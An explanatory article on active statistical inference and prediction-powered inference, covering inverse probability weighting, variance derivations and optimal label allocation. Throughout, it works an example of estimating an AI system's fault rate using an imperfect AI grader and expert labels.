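# Active statistical inference: letting a model choose which items get human labels while keeping estimates valid

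## Estimating an average from few labels and many predictions

Active statistical inference is a method for estimating a quantity, such as an average or an error rate, when checking each case is expensive but a computer model can guess every result at little cost. The guesses stand in for the unchecked cases and help a researcher choose which cases to check. Zrnic and Candès (2024) named the method in *Active Statistical Inference* and tested it on an opinion survey, US census records and protein data. It can give a narrower margin of error for the same number of checks, and that margin remains valid, at least in large samples, even when the model guesses badly.

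Many studies need labels that are expensive to collect but that a model can predict cheaply. The Pew Research Center, whose post-election survey Zrnic and Candès reused, pays each respondent in proportion to the number of questions answered. Measuring a protein's structure in the laboratory is expensive, while the AI system AlphaFold predicts the structure from the protein's amino acid sequence. The same problem now arises in evaluating AI systems. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work tasks, experts compared the output of AI models with that of human professionals, and a single comparison took over an hour on average. With 220 tasks and nine comparisons per task, each model needed 1,980 comparisons. The team also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between one expert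 and another. The grader is far cheaper, but OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for the experts.

### An invented example

Suppose a company wants to know how often its AI system gives a faulty answer. It has 10,000 answers on file, which form the *pool*, the full set of items with known features and mostly unknown labels. The *label* of an answer, written Y, is an expert's verdict on it, 1 for faulty and 0 for sound. The experts have time to label 500 answers, which is the *labelling budget*. An AI grader has already guessed the label of each of the 10,000 answers. Each guess is a *prediction*, written f(X), where X is whatever the company knows about an answer before an expert sees it. The *target* is the quantity the company wants to estimate, here the fault rate, which is the average of Y.

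The company can see from the questions that 8,000 of the answers are easy and 2,000 are hard. Among the easy ones, 10% are faulty and the grader is wrong on 2%. Among the hard ones, 60% are faulty and the grader is wrong on 32%. The grader's only errors are faulty answers that it fails to flag.

| | Answers | Faulty | Flagged by the grader | Faults the grader misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 800 | 640 | 160 |
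| Hard | 2,000 | 1,200 | 560 | 640 |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 |

The true fault rate is therefore 20%, but the company does not know this. It sees the number of answers in each group and the number the grader flags, and must pay experts to learn more.

Assuming that all errors run in one direction is a simplification, but a believable one. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared AI judges with expert graders on mathematical solutions and found that the judges tend to be lenient when a solution follows a plausible path or reaches the correct result. In two of its worked examples, the AI judge identified the student's key error but still scored the solution too high.

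Treating the expert's verdict as the truth is also a convention. In the study by Patwardhan and colleagues, experts disagreed with each other in 29% of cases. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assume that human graders either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements, and the same assumption applies in the example.

"The fault rate" is also ambiguous. It can mean the rate in these 10,000 answers or the rate the system would show across all questions of this kind. For AI benchmarks, *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates the two as "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" because their uncertainty has to be calculated differently. Zrnic and Candès estimate the second kind of rate and treat the pool as a random sample from a larger population. The example does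 the same, with a population fault rate of 20% that the pool happens to match exactly.

### Bias, variance and coverage

If the company repeated its whole study many times with fresh random draws, the estimates would vary. Their *bias* is the distance between their average and the target. Their *variance* is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and the *standard error* is the square root of the variance, which is in percentage points like the estimates themselves. More data reduces the variance but not a bias that every new item shares.

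A *95% confidence interval* is a range computed from the data by a method that should produce a range containing the target in 95% of repeated studies. The share that actually contain it is the method's *coverage*. The usual method extends the interval 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. (Zrnic and Candès use 90% intervals in their experiments, which are narrower for the same data, so their widths are not directly comparable with those of 95% intervals.) This method assumes the estimate is centred on the target. If it isn't, the interval has a reasonable width but is in the wrong place, and coverage can fall to almost zero.

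### Trusting the grader

The cheapest option is to skip the experts and report the share of answers that the grader flags. The grader flags 1,200 of 10,000 answers, or 12%, but the true rate is 20%. This wrong estimate also looks very precise, because the standard error over 10,000 predictions is only about 0.3 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 11.4% to 12.6%, and in repeated studies such an interval would almost never contain 20%.

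Notice that this grader is right on 92% of the answers. The trouble is that its mistakes do not cancel. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relation for any yes-or-no judge:

p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Here p is the share of items the judge labels "yes", θ is the share that are truly "yes", q₁ is the judge's probability of labelling a true "yes" correctly, and q₀ is its probability of labelling a true "no" correctly. With "yes" meaning faulty, the company has θ = 0.2, q₁ = 1,200/2,000 = 0.6 and q₀ = 1, which gives p = 0.12.

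An imperfect judge gives the right figure only at the one value of θ where its false alarms and misses balance. Lee and colleagues describe a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its raw score overstates accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates accuracy above that level. We therefore can't tell whether the errors cancel without already knowing the true accuracy. The bias also distorts comparisons. If a new version of the company's system halved its fault rate from 20% to 10% and the grader still recognised 60% of faults, the flagged share would fall from 12% to 6%, and a ten-point improvement would look like a six-point one.

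Someone who knows q₁ and q₀ can solve the formula for θ and get the right figure, 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.20. Lee and colleagues build their method on this correction, which dates from 1978. In practice, q₁ and q₀ come from expert labels on answers that resemble the ones under study. If the company had measured its grader only on easy answers, it would have found that the grader recognises 80% of faults, and the "corrected" fault rate would have been 15% rather than 20%. Fiedler gives a real example of a worse error. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using one set of judge error rates for two AI models produced a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one.

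So the company needs experts in any case, and has to decide which answers to show them.

### Averaging labels from hand-picked answers

Expert time seems wasted on answers the grader handles well, so suppose the company oversamples the hard ones and has the experts label 250 easy answers and 250 hard ones. They will find about 25 faults among the easy answers and about 150 among the hard ones. The plain average of the labels is then about 175/500, or 35%.

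All of those labels are correct, and the error comes entirely from the choice of items. Hard answers make up a fifth of the pool but half of the sample, and they are faulty six times as often as the other answers. Statisticians call this *selection bias*. It is hard to detect from the 500 labels alone. Their average has a standard error of about 1.8 points, which gives an ordinary-looking 95% interval from about 31% to 39%, but the true rate of 20% lies far outside it.

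Following the doubt all the way makes things worse. If the experts saw only hard answers, the average would be 60%.

In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) analyse this bias in estimates of a predictive model's average loss (a score for how wrong it is) over items picked for being informative. They show how to remove it, provided every item in the pool has some chance of being picked. The company that labels 250 easy and 250 hard answers, chosen at random within each group, meets this condition. Each easy answer had a 1 in 32 chance of reaching an expert, and each hard one had a 1 in 8 chance. Because the company set those chances itself, it can remove the bias by weighting each label by the inverse of its chance. A company that labels only hard answers cannot do this, because it has no labels from four fifths of the pool.

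These problems also arise outside AI evaluation. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) describe a policymaker who wants to estimate the share of households in poverty after an economic shock. The policymaker has demographic data on many households, a model trained on historical data and money for a limited number of surveys. An estimate based on the predictions alone would include the model's errors, which are a particular worry when the economy has changed. Surveying mainly the households the model is unsure about and averaging their replies would introduce selection bias.

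### The classical estimate

The company's safe option is to ignore the grader, label 500 answers chosen uniformly at random, and average the labels. This *classical estimate* is unbiased because each chosen answer has a 20% chance of being faulty, so the average has an expected value of 20%.

Its variance is the variance of a single label divided by the number of labels. For a label that is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, the variance is θ(1 − θ), here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The standard error is then

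√(0.16 / 500) ≈ 0.0179,

or 1.79 percentage points. A typical 95% interval reaches 3.5 points either way, for instance from 16.5% to 23.5%. (In a real study the company would put the observed share in place of the unknown θ, which changes little at this sample size.)

Even a small random sample can match the shortcuts. A random sample of 25 labels has a standard error of 8 points, so it would typically come as close to the truth as the grader's verdicts on all 10,000 answers. Seven random labels would do about as well as the plain average of the 500 hand-picked ones.

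But the classical estimate improves slowly as labels are added. Its standard error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 2,000 labels instead of 500. An interval of one point either way would take about 6,150 labels, well over half the pool. If the company cared only about these particular 10,000 answers, the standard error from 500 labels would be only slightly smaller, at 1.74 points, because 5% of the pool would already be labeled.

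If experts labelled the whole pool, the standard error for the wider population would be √(0.16 / 10,000), or 0.4 points. A grader that never erred would achieve the same without any experts. The company's grader does err, so the company cannot simply trust it, but it is right on 98% of the easy answers and 68% of the hard ones. The classical estimate makes no use of the grader, which leaves room to reduce the standard error from 1.79 points towards 0.4.

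### Where the method and its name come from

Active statistical inference still selects items at random, but each item has its own known probability of going to an expert, which is higher where the model is likely to be wrong. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) describes this as roughly giving priority to items for which the model's predictions are uncertain. The method uses predictions for the whole pool and corrects them with suitably weighted expert labels. If every item has the same probability, it reduces to prediction-powered inference, a 2023 technique that corrects predictions with uniformly sampled labels.

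Most of the method's ingredients are older, as Zrnic and Candès acknowledge. Survey statisticians have long divided populations into strata and sampled some more heavily than others, and Zrnic and Candès suggest viewing their method as stratifying a population by how certain a model is. The estimator comes from the statistics of missing data, since an unlabelled item is an item with a missing outcome. The formula for the mean is essentially one that James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao published in 1994. Someone analysing a survey with missing replies usually has to guess how likely each person was to reply, but here the researcher has the large advantage of knowing the probabilities exactly, having chosen them.

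The word "active" comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning. Zrnic and Candès often shorten their term to "active inference". Unfortunately, neuroscientists already use that name for an unrelated theory of perception and action. According to the theory, as *Active inference goes to school* describes it, the brain holds a model of what causes its sensations, predicts what will come next, and acts to keep the body within the states it needs to survive.

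Active statistical inference is related to active learning but has a different aim. According to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), the key idea of active learning is that a learning algorithm can become more accurate with fewer labelled examples if it is allowed to choose the data it learns from. Active learning aims to produce a better predictor, whereas active statistical inference uses a predictor to produce an estimate with an interval around it.

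That changes how much selection bias matters. Farquhar and colleagues found that correcting the bias helped when they fitted simple models such as linear regression, but could be useless or even harmful when they trained neural networks on little data, because a skewed sample can keep a large network from fitting its few examples too closely. A skewed sample may therefore be worth using to train a grader, but a reported fault rate of 35% is wrong if the true rate is 20%. The best items to label can also differ, since labeling an answer whose verdict is nearly random does little to improve a predictor, but such answers still add to the uncertainty of an average.

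## The estimator: predictions corrected by weighted labels

### Weighting each label by the inverse of its probability

The company can correct the misleading 35% average from its 250 easy and 250 hard answers by dividing each label by its probability of being collected. A labelled item that had a probability of 0.2 counts five times, once for itself and four times for similar items that no expert saw. The 25 or so faults among the easy answers each had a probability of 1/32, so they count 32 times each, which makes 800. The 150 faults among the hard answers each had a probability of 1/8, so they count 8 times each, which makes 1,200. The total is 2,000 faults in 10,000 answers, or 20%.

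This is *inverse probability weighting*, which survey statisticians usually credit to Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. As de Waal and Scholtus (2023) explain in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, Horvitz and Thompson showed that unequal sampling probabilities still allow an unbiased estimate, as long as the researcher knows them and none is zero.

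In symbols, let n be the size of the pool, π(X) the probability of labelling an item with features X, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) a marker that is 1 if the item gets a label and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted estimate of the average label is

(1/n) Σ Y · ξ/π(X).

The factor ξ/π(X) equals 1/π(X) with probability π(X) and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1. Averaged over many repeated studies, each item therefore contributes its label Y, although most items contribute nothing in any single study.

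An estimator that is right on average can still be far off in a single sample. In *The Circus Example*, Basu (1971) imagined a circus owner who wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one. Records from three years earlier show that an elephant named Sambo was of average weight, so the owner proposes to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random choice. They agree to pick Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other elephants with probability 1/4,900. Sambo is picked, and inverse probability weighting estimates the weight of the whole herd as 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If the big elephant Jumbo had been picked, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

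Suppose every elephant weighs 4 tonnes. The estimate is then about 4 tonnes in 99% of draws and 19,600 tonnes in the other 1%. It averages exactly 200 tonnes, the true total, but its standard error is about 1,950 tonnes. The company could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If an easy answer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to an expert were sent to one and found faulty, that one label would add ten percentage points to the estimated fault rate.

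### Weighting only the model's errors

The circus owner had a decent prediction of each elephant's weight, but the weighted estimate didn't use these predictions. A better estimate adds up the old weights and uses the new weighing only to correct the total. Suppose each elephant has gained 0.1 tonnes since the records were made. The old total is 195 tonnes, and weighing Sambo raises it to 195.1. Weighing Jumbo gives 195 + 490 = 685 tonnes, which is still a bad estimate. But the standard error falls from 1,950 tonnes to 49, because the sampling weight of 4,900 now multiplies a gain of 0.1 tonnes instead of the elephant's full weight.

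The active estimate applies the same idea to every item in the pool. Zrnic and Candès write it as

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ [ f(X) + (Y − f(X)) · ξ/π(X) ].

Every item contributes its prediction, f(X). A labelled item also contributes its *residual*, Y − f(X), divided by the probability of labelling it.

For the company, the residual is 1 when the grader missed a fault and 0 otherwise. Suppose each answer has a 5% chance of going to an expert. Each missed fault the experts find then counts 20 times and adds 0.2 points to the 12% from the predictions. Among 500 labels, they will find about 40 missed faults, so the correction is about 8 points and the estimate about 20%. If they find 46, the estimate is 21.2%. With the sample of 250 easy and 250 hard answers, they would find about 5 missed faults among the easy answers, each counting 32 times, and about 80 among the hard ones, each counting 8 times. The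 weighted total is about 800 missed faults, so the correction is again about 8 points.

### Why the estimate is unbiased for any model

The proof takes one item, with features X and label Y, and averages its contribution over the random decision to label it.

1. The average of ξ is π(X), since the decision depends only on X and chance.
2. The average of (Y − f(X)) · ξ/π(X) is therefore (Y − f(X)) · π(X)/π(X), which is Y − f(X).
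3. Adding the prediction gives f(X) + Y − f(X) = Y.
4. Every item thus contributes its true label on average, and the mean of those labels over the population is the target.

The prediction cancels in the third step, so the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate f is, even if the grader guesses at random. This depends on three other assumptions, each of which can fail in practice.

First, the formula must use the actual probability that each answer gets labeled. Suppose the experts skip half of the hard answers they receive, because those take longer, and the company keeps using the planned probabilities. The correction then picks up only half of the 640 missed faults among the hard answers, and the estimate settles around 16.8%. Second, the decision to label an answer must depend only on what the company knows before seeing the label. An expert who looks for answers that seem faulty violates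 this condition.

Second, the probabilities must be above zero. If the company sent only hard answers to the experts, nothing would correct the 160 missed faults among the easy ones, and the estimate would average 18.4%. The condition is strictly needed only where the model can be wrong. Zrnic and Candès note that an item with a perfect prediction would ideally have probability zero, but nobody knows in advance which predictions are perfect.

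Third, the prediction for an item must not depend on that item's own label. Suppose the company retrains the grader on the 500 labels, and the grader memorises them without improving on any other answers. All 500 residuals are then zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate is just the new share of flagged answers, about 12.4%. The usual remedy is to train the model on one part of the labels and measure its errors on another. Zrnic and Candès also allow the model to change during a study, provided the prediction and the labelling probability for each item depend only on earlier items.

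### The variance and its two parts

Unbiasedness says nothing about how far a single estimate may stray. For that we need the variance, and the derivation is short if each item gets its own independent coin flip. One item's contribution varies for two reasons. Its average over the flip is Y, and Y differs from item to item, which gives Var(Y). The flip itself adds more. A marker that is 1 with probability π has variance π(1 − π), and the formula multiplies it by (Y − f)/π, so the flip adds

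(Y − f)² · π(1 − π)/π² = (Y − f)² · (1/π − 1).

Summing the two parts and averaging over n independent items gives the formula of Zrnic and Candès:

Var(θ̂) = (1/n) · ( Var(Y) + E[ (Y − f(X))² · (1/π(X) − 1) ] ).

The first part, Var(Y)/n, is the uncertainty that would remain if experts labelled the whole pool. For the company, this is a standard error of 0.4 points. The second part is the extra uncertainty from leaving items unlabelled. An item adds nothing to it if its prediction is right or if it is certain to be labelled, and adds a great deal if its prediction is far off and it is unlikely to be labelled. The multiplier 1/π − 1 is 19 when π = 0.05 and 999 when π = 0.001.

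The grader is wrong by exactly 1 on 8% of answers, so the company's mean squared residual is 0.08. If every answer has a 5% chance of being labeled, the variance is (0.16 + 0.08 × 19)/10,000 and the standard error is 1.30 points. Inverse probability weighting alone is equivalent to setting every prediction to zero. The mean squared residual is then the average of Y², which is 0.2, and the standard error is 1.99 points. The classical estimate has a smaller standard error, 1.79 points, because it divides by the number of labels actually collected, which adjusts for the coin flips producing too many or too few.

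The number of labels varies under this scheme. For the company, it averages 500, with a standard deviation of about 22. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) show in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* that in a large pool the labelled share stays close to the planned one with high probability. A company with a hard limit on expert hours should still plan for fewer labels than the limit allows.

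### Equal probabilities: prediction-powered inference

If every item has the same probability, n_b/n, where n_b is the labelling budget, the active estimate becomes

(average prediction over the pool) + (1/n_b) · (sum of residuals over the labelled items).

This is the estimate of a mean in prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They call the correction for the model's error the *rectifier*. Their labelled items are separate from the pool, but the correction works the same way.

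When does this beat simply averaging 500 random labels? Both variances can be arranged in the same form:

- Prediction-powered: Var(Y)/n + E[(Y − f)²] · (1/n_b − 1/n)
- Classical: Var(Y)/n + Var(Y) · (1/n_b − 1/n)

So the predictions help exactly when the mean squared residual is smaller than the variance of the labels. For the company, these are 0.08 and 0.16, and the standard error falls from 1.79 to 1.30 points. A typical 95% interval would shrink from ±3.5 points to about ±2.5. The classical estimate would need about 950 labels to be as precise.

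Even a grader with high accuracy can fail this condition when the outcome being estimated is rare. For a yes-or-no grader, the mean squared residual is the error rate, so the company's grader must be right on more than 84% of answers before it helps at all. If only 2% of answers were faulty, Var(Y) would be 0.0196, and the grader would have to be right more than 98% of the time.

Part of that strictness comes from the coin flips. A grader that flagged every answer as faulty would have a mean squared residual of 0.8 and a standard error of 3.92 points. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) explains that if the company instead draws exactly 500 answers at random, the variance depends on how much the residuals vary, not on their mean square. An error that is the same for every answer then cancels, so with the grader that flags everything, the estimate is just the average of the 500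 labels. For the company's actual grader, a fixed draw lowers the standard error only from 1.30 to 1.25 points.

Mozer also warns against using one correction for several groups. An estimate for a group needs residuals from that group. The grader misses faults in 8% of all answers, so the overall correction is 8 points. If the company applied it to each group separately, the estimated fault rate would rise from 8% to 16% for easy answers (the true rate is 10%) and from 28% to 36% for hard ones (the true rate is 60%). The estimated gap between the groups would be 20 points instead of 50, and collecting more labels would not fix the error.

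### Shrinking poor predictions: PPI++

A poor model leaves the estimate unbiased but can make it noisier than having no model. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by multiplying the predictions by a factor λ (lambda). For a mean, their estimate is

(average label) + λ · (average prediction over the pool − average prediction over the labelled items).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it is the classical estimate. A fixed λ cannot introduce bias, because λf is just another set of predictions and the proof holds for any predictions. The value that minimises the variance is

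λ* = Cov(Y, f(X)) / ( (1 + r) · Var(f(X)) ),

where r is the number of labelled items divided by the number of unlabelled ones. Cov(Y, f(X)) is the covariance, which measures how closely labels and predictions move together. Leaving aside the factor 1 + r, this is the slope of the best straight line for predicting the label from the model's output. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the procedure *power tuning*.

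Tuning λ helps little when the grader is good. If the company had 500 labelled answers and a separate pool of 10,000, λ* would be 0.87, and tuning would lower the standard error from 1.26 to 1.24 points. If the grader instead flagged 30% of answers at random, untuned prediction-powered inference would have a standard error of 2.76 points. The best λ would be zero because the flags would be unrelated to the faults, and the company would get the classical estimate, with a standard error of 1.79 points. When a model's predictions are negatively correlated with the truth, the best λ is negative, and the predictions still lower the standard error below that of the classical estimate.

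Power tuning helps most when predictions are moderately accurate. In one simulation, Angelopoulos and colleagues drew labels from a normal distribution with variance 1 and made predictions by adding random noise to them. With little noise, power tuning performed like ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with a lot of noise it performed like the classical estimate. It clearly beat both when the noise had the same variance as the labels. The residuals then also have variance 1, so the untuned predictions bring no gain over the classical estimate, but halving the predictions reduces the residual variance to one half.

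In practice λ* is unknown, so the researcher estimates it from the labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which uses the method to evaluate automatic metrics, states the unbiasedness guarantee only for a fixed λ. The result that power tuning never does worse than the classical estimate is a large-sample result. *No Free Lunch* (2025) warns that when there are few labels, using the same ones to choose λ and compute the estimate can inflate the variance. I expect this to matter little with the company's 500 labels, but it could matter with 20.

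### Two older literatures

The active estimate is essentially the *augmented inverse probability weighted* (AIPW) estimator from research on missing data, with the predictions as the augmentation. *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models* (Bang and Robins, 2005) traces AIPW to work including *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed* (Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao, 1994). The 1994 paper concerned regressions in which some explanatory variables are missing for some people, "either by design or happenstance".

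When data are missing for reasons the analyst doesn't control, the analyst has to model both the chance of observing an outcome and the outcome itself. Bang and Robins recommend AIPW-type estimators because they are *doubly robust*, meaning that in large samples the estimate is right if either model is right. They checked this in 1,000 simulated studies of 500 people each, with a true mean of 1. Weighting alone, with a wrong model of the missingness, was off by 0.31 on average, and predictions alone, with a wrong outcome model, were off by 0.36. The combined estimate was off by at most 0.02 when one of the two models was wrong, and by 0.32 when both were.

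In active inference the model of the missingness is correct by construction, so the estimate stays valid with any predictor. Precision still depends on the predictor. In the simulations with correct probabilities, adding a good outcome model cut the variance from 0.11 to 0.04, while adding the wrong one left it at 0.11. Bang and Robins concede that a bad enough outcome model could make the combined estimate less precise than weighting alone, though they think this would be rare. This happens with the grader that flags everything, which gives 3.92 points for the combined estimate and 1.99 for weighting alone.

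Survey statisticians arrived at the same formula through *model-assisted* methods, which use a model to make an estimate more precise but rely on random sampling to keep it valid even when the model is wrong. Mozer shows that the prediction-powered estimate of a mean is identical to the *difference estimator* that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. PPI++ matches the *generalized regression estimator*, with λ acting as the regression slope. De Waal and Scholtus report that statistical agencies now use this second estimator widely, probably more often to reduce bias from people who don't respond than to reduce variance.

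Mozer complains that the recent literature does not fully acknowledge its origins in survey statistics. That seems a little unfair to the original paper, which states that its mean estimator is the difference estimator. The complaint is more justified for *PPI++*, which describes the survey techniques as limited to simple targets and as not using machine learning. Mozer notes that the survey statistician's working model can be a random forest, a standard machine-learning method. According to Mozer, the newer work mainly adds a wider range of targets and accessible software. The survey literature also has a well-developed theory of how to divide a sample between groups, which a uniform sampling rule does not use.

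## Which items to label: the sampling rule with the smallest variance

### Deriving the rule

The company's grader is wrong on 2% of the easy answers and 32% of the hard ones, so an expert is far more likely to uncover a missed fault among the hard answers. How far should the company shift its 500 labels towards them? Li and colleagues write the variance of the active estimate in a form that makes this easier to work out:

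Var(θ̂) = (1/n) · E[ e²(X)/π(X) ] + C.

Here e²(X) is the mean squared residual among items with features X. Its square root, e(X), is the *root mean squared residual*, which measures the typical size of the model's error on those items. C is the part of the variance that does not depend on the sampling rule, so the company wants the rule π that minimizes E[e²/π] while labelling at most 5% of the pool on average.

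Suppose it starts with a probability of 5% for every answer. Raising one answer's probability by a small amount δ lowers e²/π by about δ · e²/π². That is 8δ for an easy answer and 128δ for a hard one, so an extra label does 16 times as much good among the hard answers. The company should move labels from the easy answers to the hard ones. Each move helps less than the one before, and the company should stop once e²/π² is the same in both groups. At that point π is proportional to e:

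π(x) = (n_b/n) · e(x)/E[e(X)].

Zrnic and Candès call this the *oracle* rule, because it depends on errors that nobody knows before collecting the labels. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no other rule can do better. For any rule that spends exactly the budget,

(E[e])² = ( E[ (e/√π) · √π ] )² ≤ E[e²/π] · E[π] = E[e²/π] · n_b/n.

So E[e²/π] can never fall below (E[e])² · n/n_b, and the oracle rule reaches exactly that value.

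For the company, e is √0.02 ≈ 0.141 on easy answers and √0.32 ≈ 0.566 on hard ones. Under the best rule, a hard answer is therefore only four times as likely to be labeled as an easy one, even though the grader fails 16 times as often on hard answers. Using the whole budget gives labeling probabilities of 3.125% for easy answers and 12.5% for hard ones, or about 250 labels in each group. This is the same sample that gave the company a fault rate of 35% when it averaged the labels without weights.

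With the weights and the predictions, the variance is

(0.16 + 0.8 × 0.02 × 31 + 0.2 × 0.32 × 7)/10,000 = 1.104/10,000,

and the standard error is 1.05 points. A typical 95% interval reaches about 2.1 points either way. The classical estimate would need about 1,449 labels to be this precise, compared with about 952 to match uniform sampling with the same predictions (1.30 points).

When the budget is large, the formula can give probabilities above 100%. If the company could afford 5,000 labels, the formula would give each hard answer a probability of 125%. In this simple case, the solution is to label all 2,000 hard answers and spread the other 3,000 labels over the easy ones. Ma and Candès point out this problem and note that enforcing the limit generally takes numerical optimisation.

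The rule also assumes that the target is an average and that every label costs the same. For a regression coefficient, the rule has to account for each item's influence on the coefficient as well as the model's error. If label costs differ, it has to choose items with expensive labels less often.

### How much it gains over uniform sampling

Under uniform sampling E[e²/π] equals E[e²] · n/n_b, and under the oracle rule it equals (E[e])² · n/n_b. The best rule therefore multiplies this term by

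(E[e])² / E[e²].

For the company this ratio is 0.0512/0.08 = 0.64, so uniform sampling with the same predictions would need about 781 labels (500/0.64) to match the 500 well-chosen ones.

The ratio equals 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of e across the pool divided by its mean, so it depends only on the relative spread of the errors. A better grader that halved the error rate in both groups would make every estimate more precise, but the ratio would still be 0.64. If the model's errors are equally likely everywhere, v is zero and uniform sampling is best.

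The table compares four graders that are all wrong on 8% of the pool but spread their errors differently. Each row assumes 500 labels and the lowest-variance sampling rule for that grader.

| Wrong on easy answers | Wrong on hard answers | (E[e])²/E[e²] | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| 2% | 32% | 0.64 | 1.05 |
| 0% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.63 |

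In the second row, active sampling shrinks the residual term by only 10%, even though the grader fails four times as often on hard answers as on easy ones. The gain is small because the square root turns a fourfold difference in error rates into a twofold difference in e. The last row shows the opposite extreme, which the company could reach only if it stopped checking easy answers, and that would risk a biased estimate.

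Large differences in error rates are plausible for AI graders. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, give the example of a grader that can reliably check answers to "What is the capital of France?" but does poorly at judging answers about the best way to cook a hamburger. Whether a given pool has such differences must be checked with data. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, replayed sampling methods on existing human judgments of AI outputs. Unequal allocation of labels brought sizeable gains in some pools, but it could also increase the error where the automatic scores were confident and the human verdicts still varied.

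### Neyman's allocation

Survey statisticians have used a version of this rule since the 1930s. Jerzy Neyman (1934) asked how to divide a fixed number of interviews among the *strata*, or groups, of a population. The usual advice at the time, from Arthur Bowley, was to sample each stratum in proportion to its size. Neyman showed that the variance is smallest when the sample from stratum i is proportional to M_i · S_i, where M_i is the size of the stratum and S_i is the standard deviation within it. Dividing by M_i gives a sampling probability proportional to S_i. The oracle rule has the same form, with e in place of S and single items as the strata.

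Neyman was thinking of a survey of the Polish working class by the Institute for Social Problems in Warsaw. He thought it unreasonable to sample the same percentage of districts where 60% of people were workers as of districts where 5% were. But he was also wary of leaving out the districts with few workers, since together they might contain as many workers as the others, and those workers' families might live quite differently.

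The Russian statistician Alexander Tchuprow had published the formula in 1923, before Neyman. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) describe a bitter dispute over who deserved credit for the basic results of sampling theory. They still consider Neyman's paper pivotal because it turned "the dry mathematics of expectations" into plans for real surveys.

Neyman's S measures the spread of the labels, whereas e measures how far the labels are from the predictions. This difference can change the allocation a lot. Without a grader, the standard deviation of the labels is 0.30 among easy answers and 0.49 among hard ones, and Neyman's formula allocates 355 labels to easy answers and 145 to hard ones. The grader removes most of the uncertainty about the easy answers, so more of the labels can go to the hard ones. It doesn't help with the hard answers, where its root mean squared residual is 0.57, larger than the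 labels' standard deviation of 0.49.

The company could borrow another idea from stratified surveys and draw a fixed number of answers from each group instead of flipping a coin for each answer. As with a fixed draw from the whole pool, the standard error then depends on how much the residuals vary, but here within each group. The best split becomes 273 easy and 227 hard answers, and the standard error falls from 1.05 to 0.97 points. Fisch and colleagues take this approach, deriving the best allocation for strata rather than individual items and tuning the weight on the predictions separately in each stratum. This rule is coarser than one for individual items because all answers in a stratum have the same chance of being labeled.

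Neyman also warned that a wrong adjustment can produce a larger variance than proportional sampling. He advised sampling in proportion to size whenever the researcher does not yet know which characteristics the study will examine. This applies to the company too, because a sample designed to find missed faults may be poor for estimating, say, how often the AI system is rude.

### Scores that stand in for the error

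In practice the company replaces e(x) with an *uncertainty score* u(x) and labels each answer with probability

π(x) = (n_b/n) · u(x)/(average score over the pool).

Only the proportions between scores matter, so doubling every score changes nothing.

Many models that predict a yes-or-no label also give a probability p that the label is 1. Zrnic and Candès turn this into the score 2·min(p, 1 − p), which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is one half. With K classes, they use K/(K − 1) · (1 − q), where q is the probability of the most likely class, so the score is again 1 when all classes are equally likely. The score measures the chance of an error but not its size. If the labels are ratings from 1 to 5 and the target is the average rating, mistaking a 1 for a 5 adds 16 times as much to the squared residual as mistaking a 4 for a 5.

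The other common score for yes-or-no labels is √(p(1 − p)), which Wu and colleagues trace to Neyman allocation. A label that is 1 with probability p has this standard deviation, so the score equals e if p is correct and the model uses p as its prediction.

The two scores differ greatly for confident predictions. An item at p = 0.5 has a score 50 times as large as an item at p = 0.01 under the first formula, and about 5 times as large under the second. Suppose the company's grader assigns 98% confidence to every easy verdict and 68% to every hard one. These figures match its accuracy, so its confidence is *calibrated*. The first score is then 0.04 for easy answers and 0.64 for hard ones, and the company would label 100 easy and 400 hard answers. The standard error is 1.30 points, the same as with uniform sampling.

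This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. For yes-or-no verdicts, e² is the error rate, which for a calibrated model is min(p, 1 − p), so the first score is proportional to e² rather than e. Labelling in proportion to e² makes e²/π equal to E[e²] · n/n_b for every item, which is also the average under uniform sampling. The extra precision on hard answers exactly offsets the precision lost on easy ones.

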